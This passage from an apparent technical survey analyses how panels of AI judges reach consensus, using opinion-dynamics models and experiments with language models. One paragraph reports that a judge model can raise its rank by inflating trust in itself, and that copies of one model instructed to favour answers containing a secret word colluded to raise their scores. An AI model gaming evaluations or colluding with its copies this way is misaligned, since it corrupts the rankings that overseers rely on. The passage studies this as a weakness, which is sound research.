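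The main experiment covered eight models, with around 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 questions from the forum r/AskReddit for each set of criteria. On kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1551 points on a chess-style Elo scale, followed by Qwen 3 with 1538 and Claude 4 Sonnet with 1530. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 1435. When these scores are converted back to trust, Gemini's opinion counts for about 17% and Llama's for 9%, compared with 12.5% if all eight counted equally. The models' self-ratings gave a different order. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest self-rating and came third.

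Rankings of kindness have no answer key, so Chang and colleagues also tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. Their ranking was 12 swaps of neighbours away from the true order, out of a maximum of 105. This is good evidence that peer judgement carries information about competence. It is weaker evidence that the eigenvector weighting helps, because the trust scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076. With weights so nearly equal, a plain average of the judges' rows would probably give a similar ranking.

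Seven volunteers, some of them authors, also judged the eight models' kindness for comparison. The average distance between two people's trust vectors was 0.3133, and between a person and a model it was 0.3130. The first figure includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros it would be about 0.37, so the models were, if anything, closer to the people than the people were to each other. Seven people are too few to be sure of this.

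Weighting judges by their own scores relies on the assumption that a model that behaves well also judges well. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but doubt it for plain speaking. Another weakness is that a model can gain without behaving any better. Under the tree formula, a model in a group of eight would improve its odds by a quarter if it raised its trust in itself from 0.125 to 0.3 and cut its trust in the others proportionally. Models can also help each other. Chang and colleagues told copies of one model to use a secret word and to prefer answers that contained it. The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew from one to five, although they didn't always follow the instruction.

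ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard built on EigenBench, limits such effects by mixing in a small equal weight for every judge. It can't correct a preference that all the judges share and, according to its documentation, systematic agreement among judges shows up in the scores as truth.

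## Judges who anchor, ignore distant scores or answer in whole numbers

A panel can pass the graph test and still never agree. The theorem also assumes that each new score depends only on the current scores, that the weights stay the same, and that a judge can report the exact average. Language models may break any of these assumptions.

### Judges who hold on to a first score

*Anchoring* is a judge's lasting pull toward its first score or toward a fixed prior. Friedkin and Johnsen's model, which covers the pull toward first scores, gives each judge i an openness s_i between 0 and 1:

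x_i(t+1) = s_i × Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − s_i) × x_i(0)

A judge with s_i = 1 averages as before, and a judge with s_i = 0 never moves. If S is the diagonal matrix of the s_i, the update is x(t+1) = S W x(t) + (I − S) x(0). When the scores stop moving, x(t+1) and x(t) are the same column x*, and solving for it gives

x* = (I − S W)⁻¹ (I − S) x(0)

The scores settle at this point if every judge either has an anchor or hears a judge who has one, directly or through others (Boudourides, 2026, *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*).

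Suppose two judges start at 0.9 and 0.3, and in each round, each gives a weight of 0.8 to the other's current score and 0.2 to its own first score. They move to 0.42 and 0.78, then to 0.80 and 0.40, and eventually settle at 0.633 and 0.567. If each had given the 0.2 to its own current score instead, they would have agreed on 0.6. An instruction to "give some weight to your own view" can therefore produce agreement or prevent it, depending on whether the judges apply that weight to their latest scores or their first ones.

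The influence graph explains this failure once we add the missing sources. Boudourides draws judges who never change as boundary nodes, which feed their fixed scores into the rest of the network. We can treat a partly anchored judge similarly by adding a dot for its first score. This dot never changes, and an arrow of weight 0.2 runs from it to the judge. The two-judge panel then has four dots, and each added dot is a closed group, so the panel has no spanning root. It has the same structure as the debate with two advocates.

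We can find the exact mixture by following the token that traces a score back to its source. A token that starts at the first judge ends at that judge's own first score with probability 0.2/(1 − 0.8²) = 5/9, and at the other judge's first score with probability 4/9. The first judge's final score is therefore 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0.3 = 0.633. For the second judge, the two fractions are swapped. Each judge ends with its own mixture of the first scores, so no single set of consensus weights describes such a panel.

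If only one judge has an anchor, the panel agrees on that judge's first score. Suppose that in the panel of A, B and C, only C gives its first score a lasting weight, of 0.2. That first score, 0.3, is then the only closed group, so all three judges end there. C's share of the influence rises from 19% with no anchors to 100%. The scores converge slowly, with their distance from 0.3 halving about every 21 rounds. After seven rounds they are still 0.62, 0.59 and 0.51.

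If all three judges give 0.2 to their first scores, they stop at 0.736, 0.634 and 0.523, with more than a third of the original range left. When every judge has the same anchoring share g, we can follow each pattern of disagreement separately. A pattern with starting size d₀ and eigenvalue λ ends at a size d that satisfies d = (1 − g) λ d + g d₀, so

d = g d₀ / (1 − (1 − g) λ)

Patterns that fade slowly under plain averaging therefore remain most visible in the final scores. In the example panel, a share of 0.05 leaves the final scores with a range of about 0.06. In the five-judge panel repaired with one weak link, where λ is 0.95, the same share preserves half of the slowest pattern.

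When all judges anchor equally, the π-weighted average of their scores does not change. The three final scores above still have a π-weighted average of 0.649, although no judge ends at that score. The panel also settles sooner with anchors. With g = 0.2, the remaining movement is multiplied by 0.44 each round, compared with 0.545 under plain averaging.

To reduce the remaining range, a designer might try to make one judge more open. Boudourides derives that this raises the final scores if the average that judge receives at the end is above its first score, and lowers them if it is below. In the example, C started at 0.3 and receives an average of 0.578 at the end, so making C more open raises all three final scores, while making A more open lowers them.

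Updating the anchors between discussions works better. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of discussions, each starting from the final opinions of the one before. In its example, five agents each give a weight of 0.1 to their own opinion at the start of the discussion and split the rest equally among all five. One agent starts at 1 and the others at 0. After the first discussion, that agent is at 0.28 and the others are at 0.18. After the second, they are at 0.208 and 0.198. Further discussions bring everyone to 0.2, the plain mean of the original opinions.

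A program can do the same if its prompts quote each judge's first answer, as the prompts did in one of He and colleagues' discussions. Every few rounds, the program would replace the quoted answer with the judge's latest one. This removes only the anchoring caused by the quotation. A judge may also return to its first score because it rereads the work and forms the same opinion again, and changing the quoted answer would not prevent that. The section on whether language models update by averaging covers how well the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits them.

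Wang and colleagues also consider agents who keep their opinion when it is too far from the group's median. In the five-agent example, the agent at 1 refuses to move during the first discussion and draws the others up to 0.643. The others are then close enough for that agent to start compromising, and everyone ends at 5/7, or about 0.71, instead of the 0.2 they would have reached without the refusal. Wang and colleagues prove that the group still reaches consensus if the agents tolerate a distance from the median of at least half the initial range.

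### A prior that every judge shares

A language model may also favour a particular score, such as 7 out of 10, regardless of the work or the discussion. Suppose that every judge gives a share g of its next score to the same fixed score p:

x(t+1) = (1 − g) W x(t) + g p **1**

W leaves the column of ones, **1**, unchanged, so subtracting p from every score gives

x(t) − p **1** = (1 − g)^t W^t (x(0) − p **1**)

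Averaging can't increase the largest distance from p, and the factor (1 − g)^t shrinks that distance to zero. Every judge's score therefore converges to p from any starting score, even if W has two closed groups or a cycle.

The judges approach each other faster than they approach the prior p. Each round multiplies their disagreement by (1 − g)|λ₂| in the long run, and their distance from p by 1 − g. For the panel of A, B and C with g = 0.1 and p = 0.3, these factors are 0.49 and 0.9, so the disagreement halves about every round and the distance from p about every 6.6 rounds.

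| Round | A | B | C | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.732 | 0.597 | 0.435 | 0.297 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.550 | 0.511 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 0.489 | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.436 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.000 |
| 40 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.000 |

The judges first agree and then move together toward 0.3. A program that stops when the range of scores falls below 0.01 would stop after round 6 and report about 0.485. With a limit of 0.001, it would stop after round 9 and report 0.435. This stopping rule is safe for plain averaging but not here, because the final verdict can lie outside the current range of scores.

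A shared prior also pushes different answers toward the same mark. If plain averaging would have given two answers 0.8 and 0.5, five more rounds of discussion after the judges agree would reduce the difference from 0.3 to 0.18. The better answer still scores higher, so a ranking might not change, but a fixed pass mark would give different results.

In the influence graph, the prior is an extra dot with arrows to every judge. It is the only closed group, so it is the spanning root. The equation is the same as for a panel with a fixed reference grader. A designer who adds a grader knows it is there, but the prior appears in no prompt, so an exposure graph drawn from the prompts omits it.

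If the judges have different priors, each prior is a separate closed group, and the judges' scores generally settle at different values. The anchoring formula gives the final scores once the priors replace the first scores. With priors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and a share of 0.2, A, B and C would end at 0.736, 0.634 and 0.523, whatever their first scores were.

Designers can therefore tell the two kinds of anchoring apart by starting several discussions of the same answer from different made-up first scores. The final scores will vary with those numbers if the judges treat them as their own first scores and anchor to them, but will be the same each time if the judges have fixed priors. A control run without peer scores also helps, since a judge with a prior should drift toward that prior even when it is alone.

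### Graphs that change from round to round

The matrix W changes between rounds when a program shuffles the speaking order or silences a debater. The powers of a single matrix then no longer describe the discussion, and testing each round's graph separately is too strict.

Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved a less strict condition for convergence in a model of particles moving at the same speed. Each particle repeatedly turns to the average heading of itself and its neighbours within a fixed radius, so links are two-way but change as the particles move. All headings converge if time can be divided into successive windows of bounded length such that the links in each window together connect all the particles. They also showed that if one particle is a leader with a fixed heading, the others converge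 to that heading when the links to the leader recur often enough.

Luc Moreau extended the result to one-way links in 2005, and the preprint *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems* contains the argument. Ren and Beard proved a closely related theorem using spanning trees. For AI judges, their results mean that a panel reaches consensus under these conditions:

- Every judge's own weight stays above some fixed floor η.
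- Every other weight is either zero or above η.
- For some fixed T, the arrows from any T successive rounds, drawn in one graph, contain a spanning arborescence.

The proof for a fixed W needs only one change. For a panel of n judges, we divide the discussion into windows of T rounds and take n(n − 2) + 1 of them. At least one judge is a spanning root in n − 1 of these windows. We choose such a judge and follow the set of judges who have already taken some share of that judge's score. Nobody leaves the set, because every judge keeps some weight on their own score. Until the set contains everyone, it gains a member in each window where the chosen judge is a root, because an arrow leads out of the set.

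After all the windows, which take m rounds in total, every judge has a share of at least η^m from the same source, so the range is at most 1 − η^m times its original size. This proves that the judges will agree but is useless for forecasting how fast. With three judges, windows of two rounds and a floor of 0.1, it guarantees only that the range shrinks by at least one hundred-millionth every eight rounds.

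Actual panels can agree much faster. Suppose A and B adopt their mean in odd rounds, and B and C adopt theirs in even rounds. No single round has a spanning root, but any two successive rounds together do. If the scores start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they are 0.75, 0.525 and 0.525 after two rounds. After six rounds their range is 0.014, and they eventually converge to 0.6. In general, as Moreau notes, the final value depends on the sequence of graphs as well as on the first scores. A designer who shuffles the order at random therefore can't calculate one set of consensus weights in advance.

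The limit on window length matters when links are one-way. *Convergence to consensus in multiagent systems and the lengths of inter-communication intervals* (2011) recalls an example by Moreau in which the windows grow longer and agreement fails. We can build a similar case with judges L at 0, H at 1 and a go-between M, who also starts at 1:

1. M moves halfway to L's score in each of two rounds. L then moves halfway to M's.
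2. M moves halfway to H's score in each of three rounds. H then moves halfway to M's.
3. M returns to L for four rounds, then to H for five, and so on.

M is always very close to L or H by the time either one listens. Their moves are at most 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on, which add up to no more than 1/4. L and H therefore stay at least 0.75 apart, even though each keeps influencing the other through M and every weight used is at least one half. With two-way links, L would have to listen while M was still far away. Moreau proves that the panel then reaches agreement even if the windows grow without limit, as long as the links keep connecting the whole panel.

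The floor on the weights matters too. Let two judges start at 0.9 and 0.3 and give each other a weight of 1/(2(t+1)) in round t. Each round multiplies the gap by t/(t+1), so after t rounds the gap is 0.6/(t+1), which tends to zero. If the weight is 1/(2(t+1)²) instead, the gap after many rounds is

0.6 × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 0.3

The judges' scores settle at 0.75 and 0.45, even though the judges never entirely stop taking each other's scores into account. After only five rounds, the gap between the scores is 0.1 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

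Shi and Johansson (2011), in *The Role of Persistent Graphs in the Agreement Seeking of Social Networks*, call an arrow persistent if its weights over all rounds add up to infinity. They prove that agreement is possible only if the persistent arrows have a spanning root. The weights 1/(2(t+1)) add up to infinity, while 1/(2(t+1)²) add up to a finite number. A judge that keeps a running mean of every score it has read gives the newest one a weight of about 1/t, so its shrinking adjustments would slow agreement without preventing it.

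A persistent root doesn't always guarantee a shared verdict, even when no judge stops listening to the others. *Discrete-time Consensus Systems under Persistent Flow and Non-Instantaneous Reciprocal Interactions* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes three agents who start at 1, 1 and 0. In each round, two of them almost swap values while the third waits. The weight that each swapping agent gives its own value is positive but fades toward zero. In round t, the gap between the highest and lowest values is multiplied by at least 1 − 1/t². From the second round onward, these lower bounds multiply to 1/2, so the gap never falls below 1/2.

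This is the two-judge swap again, but checking only that own weights are positive would miss it. Xia and colleagues show that if every own weight stays above a positive floor, the weights on peers don't need one. The judges then reach a shared verdict if the persistent arrows have a spanning root and their total weights over each window of fixed length stay within a constant ratio of one another.

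### Judges who ignore distant scores

The weights may also depend on the scores. *Consensus in Social Networks* (Kivinen and Tumennasan, 2016) gives an example with four agents who start at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first agent gives its neighbour half its weight when their opinions are close, but less and less when they are far apart. The last agent does the same at the other end of the scale. With one choice of the example's parameter, the outer two approach 0.2 and 0.8 while the middle two keep swinging between the centre and the ends. The outer agents repeatedly give their neighbours half their weight, so these weights add up to infinity, but they do this only when the opinions are already close, so their own opinions barely change.

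Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a simpler rule in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (2002). Each judge averages its own score with all those within a fixed distance of it and ignores the rest. Suppose six judges start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with a limit of 0.25. After one round, the lower three are all at 0.2 and the upper three at 0.8. The groups are then 0.6 apart and continue to ignore each other. If every judge's prompt contains all six scores, the exposure graph has every possible arrow, but the graph of realised influence has two closed groups.

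With a limit of 0.45, the judges at 0.3 and 0.7 use each other's scores and gradually bring the two groups together. All six agree on 0.5 after four rounds. Adding a seventh judge can have the same effect without changing the limit. If that judge starts at 0.5, its score is within 0.25 of both 0.3 and 0.7, so the judges at those scores can use it. The seventh judge stays at 0.5 throughout, and all seven agree on that score after seven rounds.

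The same panel can therefore agree on one answer and split on another. If the limit is below 1, the panel can't have consensus in the theorem's sense, because judges who start at 0 and 1 with nobody between them will stay there. When all judges have the same limit, though, every link is two-way, and each judge gives equal weight to every score it uses, so no positive weight is below 1/n. Proskurnikov and colleagues prove that scores converge under these conditions, and that each group that stays connected reaches a common value.

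When judges have different limits on how far away a score can be before they ignore it, one judge may use another's score while its own is ignored. This gives the judge with the narrower limit more influence on the result. For example, suppose A starts at 0.3 with a limit of 0.5, and B starts at 0.7 with a limit of 0.25. A averages the two scores and moves to 0.5, while B stays at 0.7. The gap is now within B's limit too, so both judges move to 0.6, which is closer to B's starting score than to A's.

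A designer might introduce such a limit to stop a faulty judge from pulling the others' scores away. The other judges would then ignore a stray 0, but they could also ignore a low score from the only judge who found a serious error. A safer version would record each ignored score and send the answer to a person if a group of judges remains outside the limit.

### Whole numbers and labels

Many judges give whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so they can't report the small changes that averaging requires. Suppose two judges start at 3 and 4, and each gives its own score a weight of 0.6 and the other's a weight of 0.4. Their averages are 3.4 and 3.6, which round back to 3 and 4. The scores never change, although without rounding they would converge on 3.5.

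Lowering each judge's weight on its own score to 0.4 doesn't help, because the averages are then 3.6 and 3.4 and the judges swap scores in every round. They agree only when that weight is 0.5, because both averages are then 3.5 and the judges round them in the same direction.

A larger gap can also freeze. If both judges have own weight w and start d marks apart, each tries to move by (1 − w)d, and rounding cancels any move of less than half a mark. They therefore stay put whenever

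d < 0.5 / (1 − w)

With w = 0.9, two judges freeze at any gap below 5. On a scale from 1 to 5, one can therefore stay at 1 and the other at 5, even though each gives the other's score a tenth of the weight in every round. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same judges would freeze only if their scores were less than 5 marks apart, which is a twentieth of the scale.

A panel that always applies the same rule to whole-number marks must eventually stop changing its marks or repeat a cycle, because only finitely many sets of marks are possible and each set always leads to the same next one. The simplest remedy is to keep decimals during the discussion and round only the final verdict. If the judges write their own revisions, a finer scale may help, but only if they use the additional marks; judges who score from 0 to 100 only in multiples of 10 are using just eleven marks.

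Labels such as "pass" and "fail" can also keep judges from agreeing. Suppose four judges all see one another, and each adopts the majority label among the other three. If two start with "pass" and two with "fail", each "pass" judge sees one "pass" and two "fails", and each "fail" judge sees the reverse. All four change their labels, and in the next round they all change back. They keep switching forever, even though the influence graph has cycles of lengths 2 and 3 and so has period 1.

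If each judge instead reported a probability of "pass" and adopted the mean of the other three, the scores would move from 1 and 0 to 1/3 and 2/3, then to 5/9 and 4/9, and converge to 1/2. The theorem applies to these probabilities but not to the labels. A program could average the probabilities and choose a label at the end, though in this example it would need a rule for ties.

Taking turns would also end the alternation, but the panel would agree on the opposite of the first judge's initial verdict. If a "pass" judge goes first, it sees two "fails" and one "pass" and changes to "fail". The remaining "pass" judge then sees three "fails" and changes when its turn comes, so the panel agrees on "fail".

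### Noise in every round

A language model may give a slightly different score each time it receives the same prompt. Proskurnikov and colleagues point out that even an arbitrarily small disturbance destroys exact consensus. Averaging reduces the existing disagreement, but each revision adds some.

We can work out the remaining level for one pattern of disagreement. Let d(t) be its size after t rounds and λ its eigenvalue, and suppose that each round adds independent noise e(t) with mean zero and variance σ²:

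d(t+1) = λ d(t) + e(t)

The new noise is independent of the old disagreement, so their variances add. If v is the variance once it has stopped changing, then v = λ² v + σ², which gives

v = σ² / (1 − λ²)

The square root of v is the noise floor. It is σ when λ is 0, 1.7σ when λ is 0.8 and 3.2σ when λ is 0.95. A slow panel therefore has a higher floor, as well as needing more rounds to approach it.

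For two judges with equal own weights, d is the gap between their scores. If the noise in each judge's score has a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 = 0.071. With own weights of 0.9, λ is 0.8 and the floor is 0.071/0.6 = 0.118. From starting scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the original disagreement falls to about this level after seven rounds. After that, more rounds change the gap at random without bringing the judges closer overall.

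A stopping rule has to allow for this. If the program waits for the gap to fall below 0.01 and the noise is normally distributed, only about 7% of rounds will meet that limit once the panel has reached its floor. The program will then stop by chance, not because the judges have come closer. A designer can estimate σ by having the judges revise repeatedly from identical prompts, and then set the limit above the floor.

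Noise moves the verdict too. The average with weights π would stay constant without noise, but now receives a random push in every round, with nothing to pull it back. If each judge's noise has standard deviation s, then after t rounds the accumulated pushes have a standard deviation of

s × √(t × Σ πᵢ²)

For A, B and C with s = 0.05, this is 0.03 after one round and 0.08 after seven. Running more rounds after the panel has agreed therefore makes its verdict less repeatable.

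Anchoring limits this wandering. If every judge puts a weight of 0.1 on a fixed prior or on its own first score, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise can't exceed 0.07 in this panel, however long it runs. But as described above, the verdict then drifts toward the prior or the judges never fully agree. A program that does the averaging, starting from the judges' first scores, adds no new noise, so it needs no anchors.

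## Whether language models update by averaging

When judges write their own revisions, W describes behaviour that a designer has to measure. DeGroot's model predicts that the judges will agree, that their disagreement will shrink at a rate set by the second eigenvalue, and that they will end at the π-weighted average of their first scores. Experiments with language models give fair support to the first two predictions, but the third mostly fails.

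### The right speed and the wrong destination

Yazici and colleagues had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, and published a dataset of 764 experiments. They first prompted each agent to play someone who was for, against or neutral on the topic. In later prompts, they showed each agent its own last message and its neighbours', and usually specified how much weight to give its own. This was 80% for "self-confident" agents and 60% for "open-minded" ones, with the rest split equally among the neighbours. GPT-5 nano then scored each message on a seven-step scale, which the researchers rescaled from 0 to 1.

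The agents' scores converged in 50 discussions of Bitcoin, with their standard deviation falling roughly exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Over 315 experiments on all the topics, it ended at 0.083 on average, which is half a step on the scale. In another 108 experiments, the prompts described the agents as stubborn or open-minded but gave no percentages, and the standard deviation ended at 0.165. So part of the agreement comes from telling the models to average. A judging panel told only to "revise your score if you wish" is closer to the experiments without percentages.

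The result on speed is more striking. For 110 experiments, the researchers computed the second eigenvalue of the matrix W in the prompts and counted the rounds until the standard deviation had halved. The average counts were close to the halving times that the formula gives, although the researchers had not fitted W to the discussions. However, the weight agents give themselves has a large effect on this eigenvalue. If 20 agents all hear one another, it is 0.79 with own weights of 0.8 and 0.58 with own weights of 0.6. The researchers also varied the self-confident agents' own weight between 65% and 90% to widen the range of eigenvalues. Agents who obeyed the instruction about stubbornness could therefore produce much of the match regardless of which arrows the graph had. But denser graphs also converged faster when the researchers grouped the runs by density, so the arrows seem to have had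 some effect of their own.

DeGroot's formula predicted the final opinions poorly, missing them by an average of 0.32. With three possible outcomes (for, neutral, against), it was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With two outcomes, it was right 60% of the time. These runs were a weak test of the formula, though. When 20 agents draw their stances at random, the plain mean of their first scores is nearly always close to 0.5 (its standard deviation is about 0.09), so the formula forecasts a roughly neutral verdict almost every time.

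A further 150 experiments are stronger evidence because they began with a large majority on one side. Groups that started against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that started in favour could still end up against it. On veganism, groups tended towards being in favour. Averaging would have kept each group near its opening majority. The set-up may explain some of this, since the role of Bitcoin lover or hater was assigned only in the opening prompt and agents could drop it afterwards.

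### Measuring one update at a time

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* avoids both role-play and the scoring of messages. It tests eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 45 claims: 15 facts, 15 popular myths and 15 questions with no settled answer. In each test, the chat history shows the model giving one of seven probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.95, that the claim is true. Another "participant" then states one of the same seven probabilities, in one of four wordings, and the model gives an updated figure. To remove sampling noise, the program averages all the two-digit replies the model could give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one.

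That makes 49 pairs of scores × 45 claims × 4 wordings = 8,820 tests per model. Another 315 tests per model are a control with no peer, in which the prompt only asks the model to reconsider. The total across all eight models is 73,080 tests.

The main quantity is the realised weight, which is how far a judge moves toward its peer's score divided by the distance between their scores. Under averaging, it is always between 0 and 1. But if a judge at 0.35 sees a peer at 0.65 and moves past it to 0.80, the weight is 1.5, and if the judge moves away from it to 0.29, the weight is −0.2. The paper computes realised weights only when the two scores are at least 0.30 apart, because dividing by a small distance magnifies small errors.

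| Model | New score outside the two scores | Same, counting only moves against the model's own drift | Moved away from the peer | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.07 | −0.03 |
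| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.05 | −0.08 |

If the models averaged, the first three columns would be zero. The first column overstates how often averaging fails, because a model that drifts upward whenever it is asked to reconsider will often overshoot both scores without reacting to the peer. The second column corrects for this by counting only escapes in the direction opposite to the drift in the control. The rates in that column are between 4% and 13% for every model except the smallest. A steady pull toward a fixed prior can't produce these escapes, so they are real, though not very frequent, failures of averaging.

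The third column needs more careful interpretation. The paper describes moves away from the peer as active repulsion, and proves that no matrix with non-negative weights can reproduce them. The proof holds for a matrix that covers only the two visible scores, but a pull toward a prior can produce the same moves without repulsion. Suppose the judge at 0.35 gives its peer at 0.65 a weight of 0.1, which would take it to 0.38, and then gives a prior at 0 a weight of 0.3. It ends at 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.266, so the realised weight on the peer is −0.28. With no peer it would have ended at 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245, so the peer pulled it up. Negative realised weights are therefore weak evidence of repulsion until someone subtracts the no-peer control.

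The last two columns give the average change in a pair's mean score when each member revises in response to the other. The smallest Qwen model becomes more confident in both true and false claims. Llama's scores rise on true claims and fall on false ones, which is also inconsistent with averaging but is desirable in a judge.

Single exchanges might not predict whole discussions, so the paper also reports 640 runs in which 12 real agents interacted for eight rounds on complete, ring, star or small-world graphs. Averaging can never widen the range of scores, but the range widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model.

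The paper then compared two predictors of each agent's next score: a function interpolated from the model's own grid and DeGroot averaging. DeGroot's errors were 1.3 to 4 times larger. The comparison somewhat favored the interpolated function, because it came from each model's measurements while DeGroot's weight on the peer was set to 0.5. A DeGroot model with a measured weight would have been a better comparison.

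### What connectivity was never supposed to explain

The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on simulations of 10,000 agents that use the interpolated functions in place of the models. The simulations cover 27 graphs, three starting means, and up to 10% of agents fixed at 0.95. After 30 rounds, algebraic connectivity (an eigenvalue that measures how well connected a graph is) and the average number of neighbours explained 0% of the variation in the final mean beyond what other factors explained. The paper concludes that a designer choosing between graphs "is adjusting a variable that hardly matters".

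In DeGroot's theory, however, connectivity governs how fast agents agree, not what score they agree on. If 10,000 perfect averagers started from randomly assigned scores, they would finish close to their starting mean on any well-connected graph, and connectivity would again explain about 0% of where they finished. The finding therefore can't refute the theory. A proper test would compare connectivity with the number of rounds to agreement. Yazici and colleagues did this using the second eigenvalue and found a relationship.

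Other results in the same simulations do contradict DeGroot's model. Under averaging, raising every starting score by 0.1 raises the verdict by 0.1. In the simulations, the final mean hardly depended on the starting mean for the two smallest Qwen models. A 0.1 rise in the starting mean added only 0.002 to the final mean for Llama and 0.017 to 0.049 for four other models. Only the 3B Qwen model behaved roughly as DeGroot's model predicts, and the paper attributes this to a drift too weak to dominate within 30 rounds.

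The agents held at 0.95 also had less effect than they would have had under averaging. With a starting mean of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5 on each peer, holding a tenth of the agents at 0.95 would raise the final mean by about 0.36 in 30 rounds. The largest effect in the simulations was 0.15.

The 12-agent runs with real models are consistent with this. On false claims, changing the graph moved a model's final probability by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Both these runs and the simulations use only two false claims, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use 10% of their brains, so they are weak evidence about which models generally come to believe myths in groups. The choice of these two claims may also explain why groups of the 7B Qwen model came to believe them, although the model's average shift over all 15 myths was slightly negative.

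### Fitting equations to finished discussions

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which adds a lasting pull toward each agent's first opinion, has had more success with larger models. Abedini and colleagues fitted it to discussions among four to eight agents, using Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and four open models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions, giving a probability for each option in each of ten rounds. One agent in each group never changed its answer.

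The fitted equations explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the reported probabilities (R² of 0.85 to 0.98). Fitted only to the rounds up to 7, the equations predicted rounds 8 to 10 with an R² of 0.77 to 0.97. They fitted Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B best and the smallest model, with 14 billion parameters, worst.

These are good fits, but the agents do not apply the equation themselves. The researchers chose its parameters afterwards to match the agents' reports as closely as possible, and a flexible equation can follow a smooth curve for many reasons. The held-out rounds are a better test, though perhaps an easy one. The researchers report that discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing changes after round 7 might do nearly as well as the equation.

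The unyielding agent gives a more independent check. The researchers took questions that the group got right in its absence and counted how many agents went from the right answer to a wrong one when it was present. In groups of six, the share was 65% when the unyielding agent sat at the hub of a star, 33% when everyone heard everyone, and 24% when it sat at the edge. Plain averaging predicts that it wins over everybody from any of these positions, sooner from the hub. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts a partial win whose size depends on the position. If a member gives 0.1 to its first opinion, 0.45 to its current one and 0.45 to the hub's, it settles at the x that solves

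x = 0.1 × first opinion + 0.45 x + 0.45 × hub's opinion

which is 82% of the way to the hub. Since most discussions had settled by round ten, lasting anchors are a better explanation of the partial wins than slow averaging.

He and colleagues fitted both models to discussions of the fictional Noah, this time among five copies of one language model. DeGroot's model left a total squared error of 0.009 for DeepSeek V3, 0.11 for Qwen2.5, 0.33 for GPT-4o mini, 0.47 for Llama 3.3 and 1.10 for Mistral Large. These errors suggest that DeepSeek V3 averages almost perfectly and that Mistral Large updates in some other way, but each figure comes from one discussion, with 20 free weights fitted to 95 score changes. If the DeepSeek agents soon agreed and then repeated themselves, nearly any W would fit their scores well.

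When the prompts also quoted each agent's first opinion, the fitted openness to others (s_i in the Friedkin–Johnsen model) averaged between 0.82 and 0.98, so even this reminder anchored the models only lightly to their first opinions.

### Weights that depend on the question and the speaker

The theorem requires W to stay fixed throughout a discussion, and the formula for π is most useful if the same W holds for every piece of work. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to each question separately and found that the weights varied between questions. Influence went mainly to agents that were more confident than the others at the start, and often to just one or a few of them. Such a panel can still satisfy the theorem on each question if its weights don't change during the discussion, but a designer can't compute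 its consensus weights before the judges have read the work. Whether giving confident judges more influence helps depends on whether they are usually right.

Wording also changes the weights. With the same graph, starting scores and encounters, the 10,000 agents ended at a mean of 0.30 when the 3B Qwen model's simulated peers sounded certain and 0.61 when those peers hedged.

Whether newer models revise an estimate also depends on who challenges it and in which direction. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), models played an auditor estimating an account, such as the allowance for unpaid debts. Someone then told the model, without new evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low. Across twelve model settings, the models gave way to a senior partner, a colleague and a reviewer from another firm, but mostly not to the client's finance chief. Some models revised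 only toward the more cautious estimate. The challengers gave a direction but no figure, so the experiment cannot measure realised weights.

One-sided revision would greatly change a judging panel's verdict. Suppose A, B and C start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and accept a peer's score only when it is lower than their own. C never moves, B moves toward C, and A follows B. Under this rule, the panel always ends at the harshest judge's score, which here is 0.3 instead of 0.649.

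There is also evidence that language models give extra weight to disagreement. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model cut its confidence more sharply after contrary advice than an ideal Bayesian observer would. A judge that averages would give a peer's score the same weight whether or not the peer agreed with it.

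Finally, *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) suggests that other agents affect a language model only through its current prompt, with no inner state that builds up over the rounds. This supports drawing the influence graph from the prompts, as described earlier.

### When the answer is a choice

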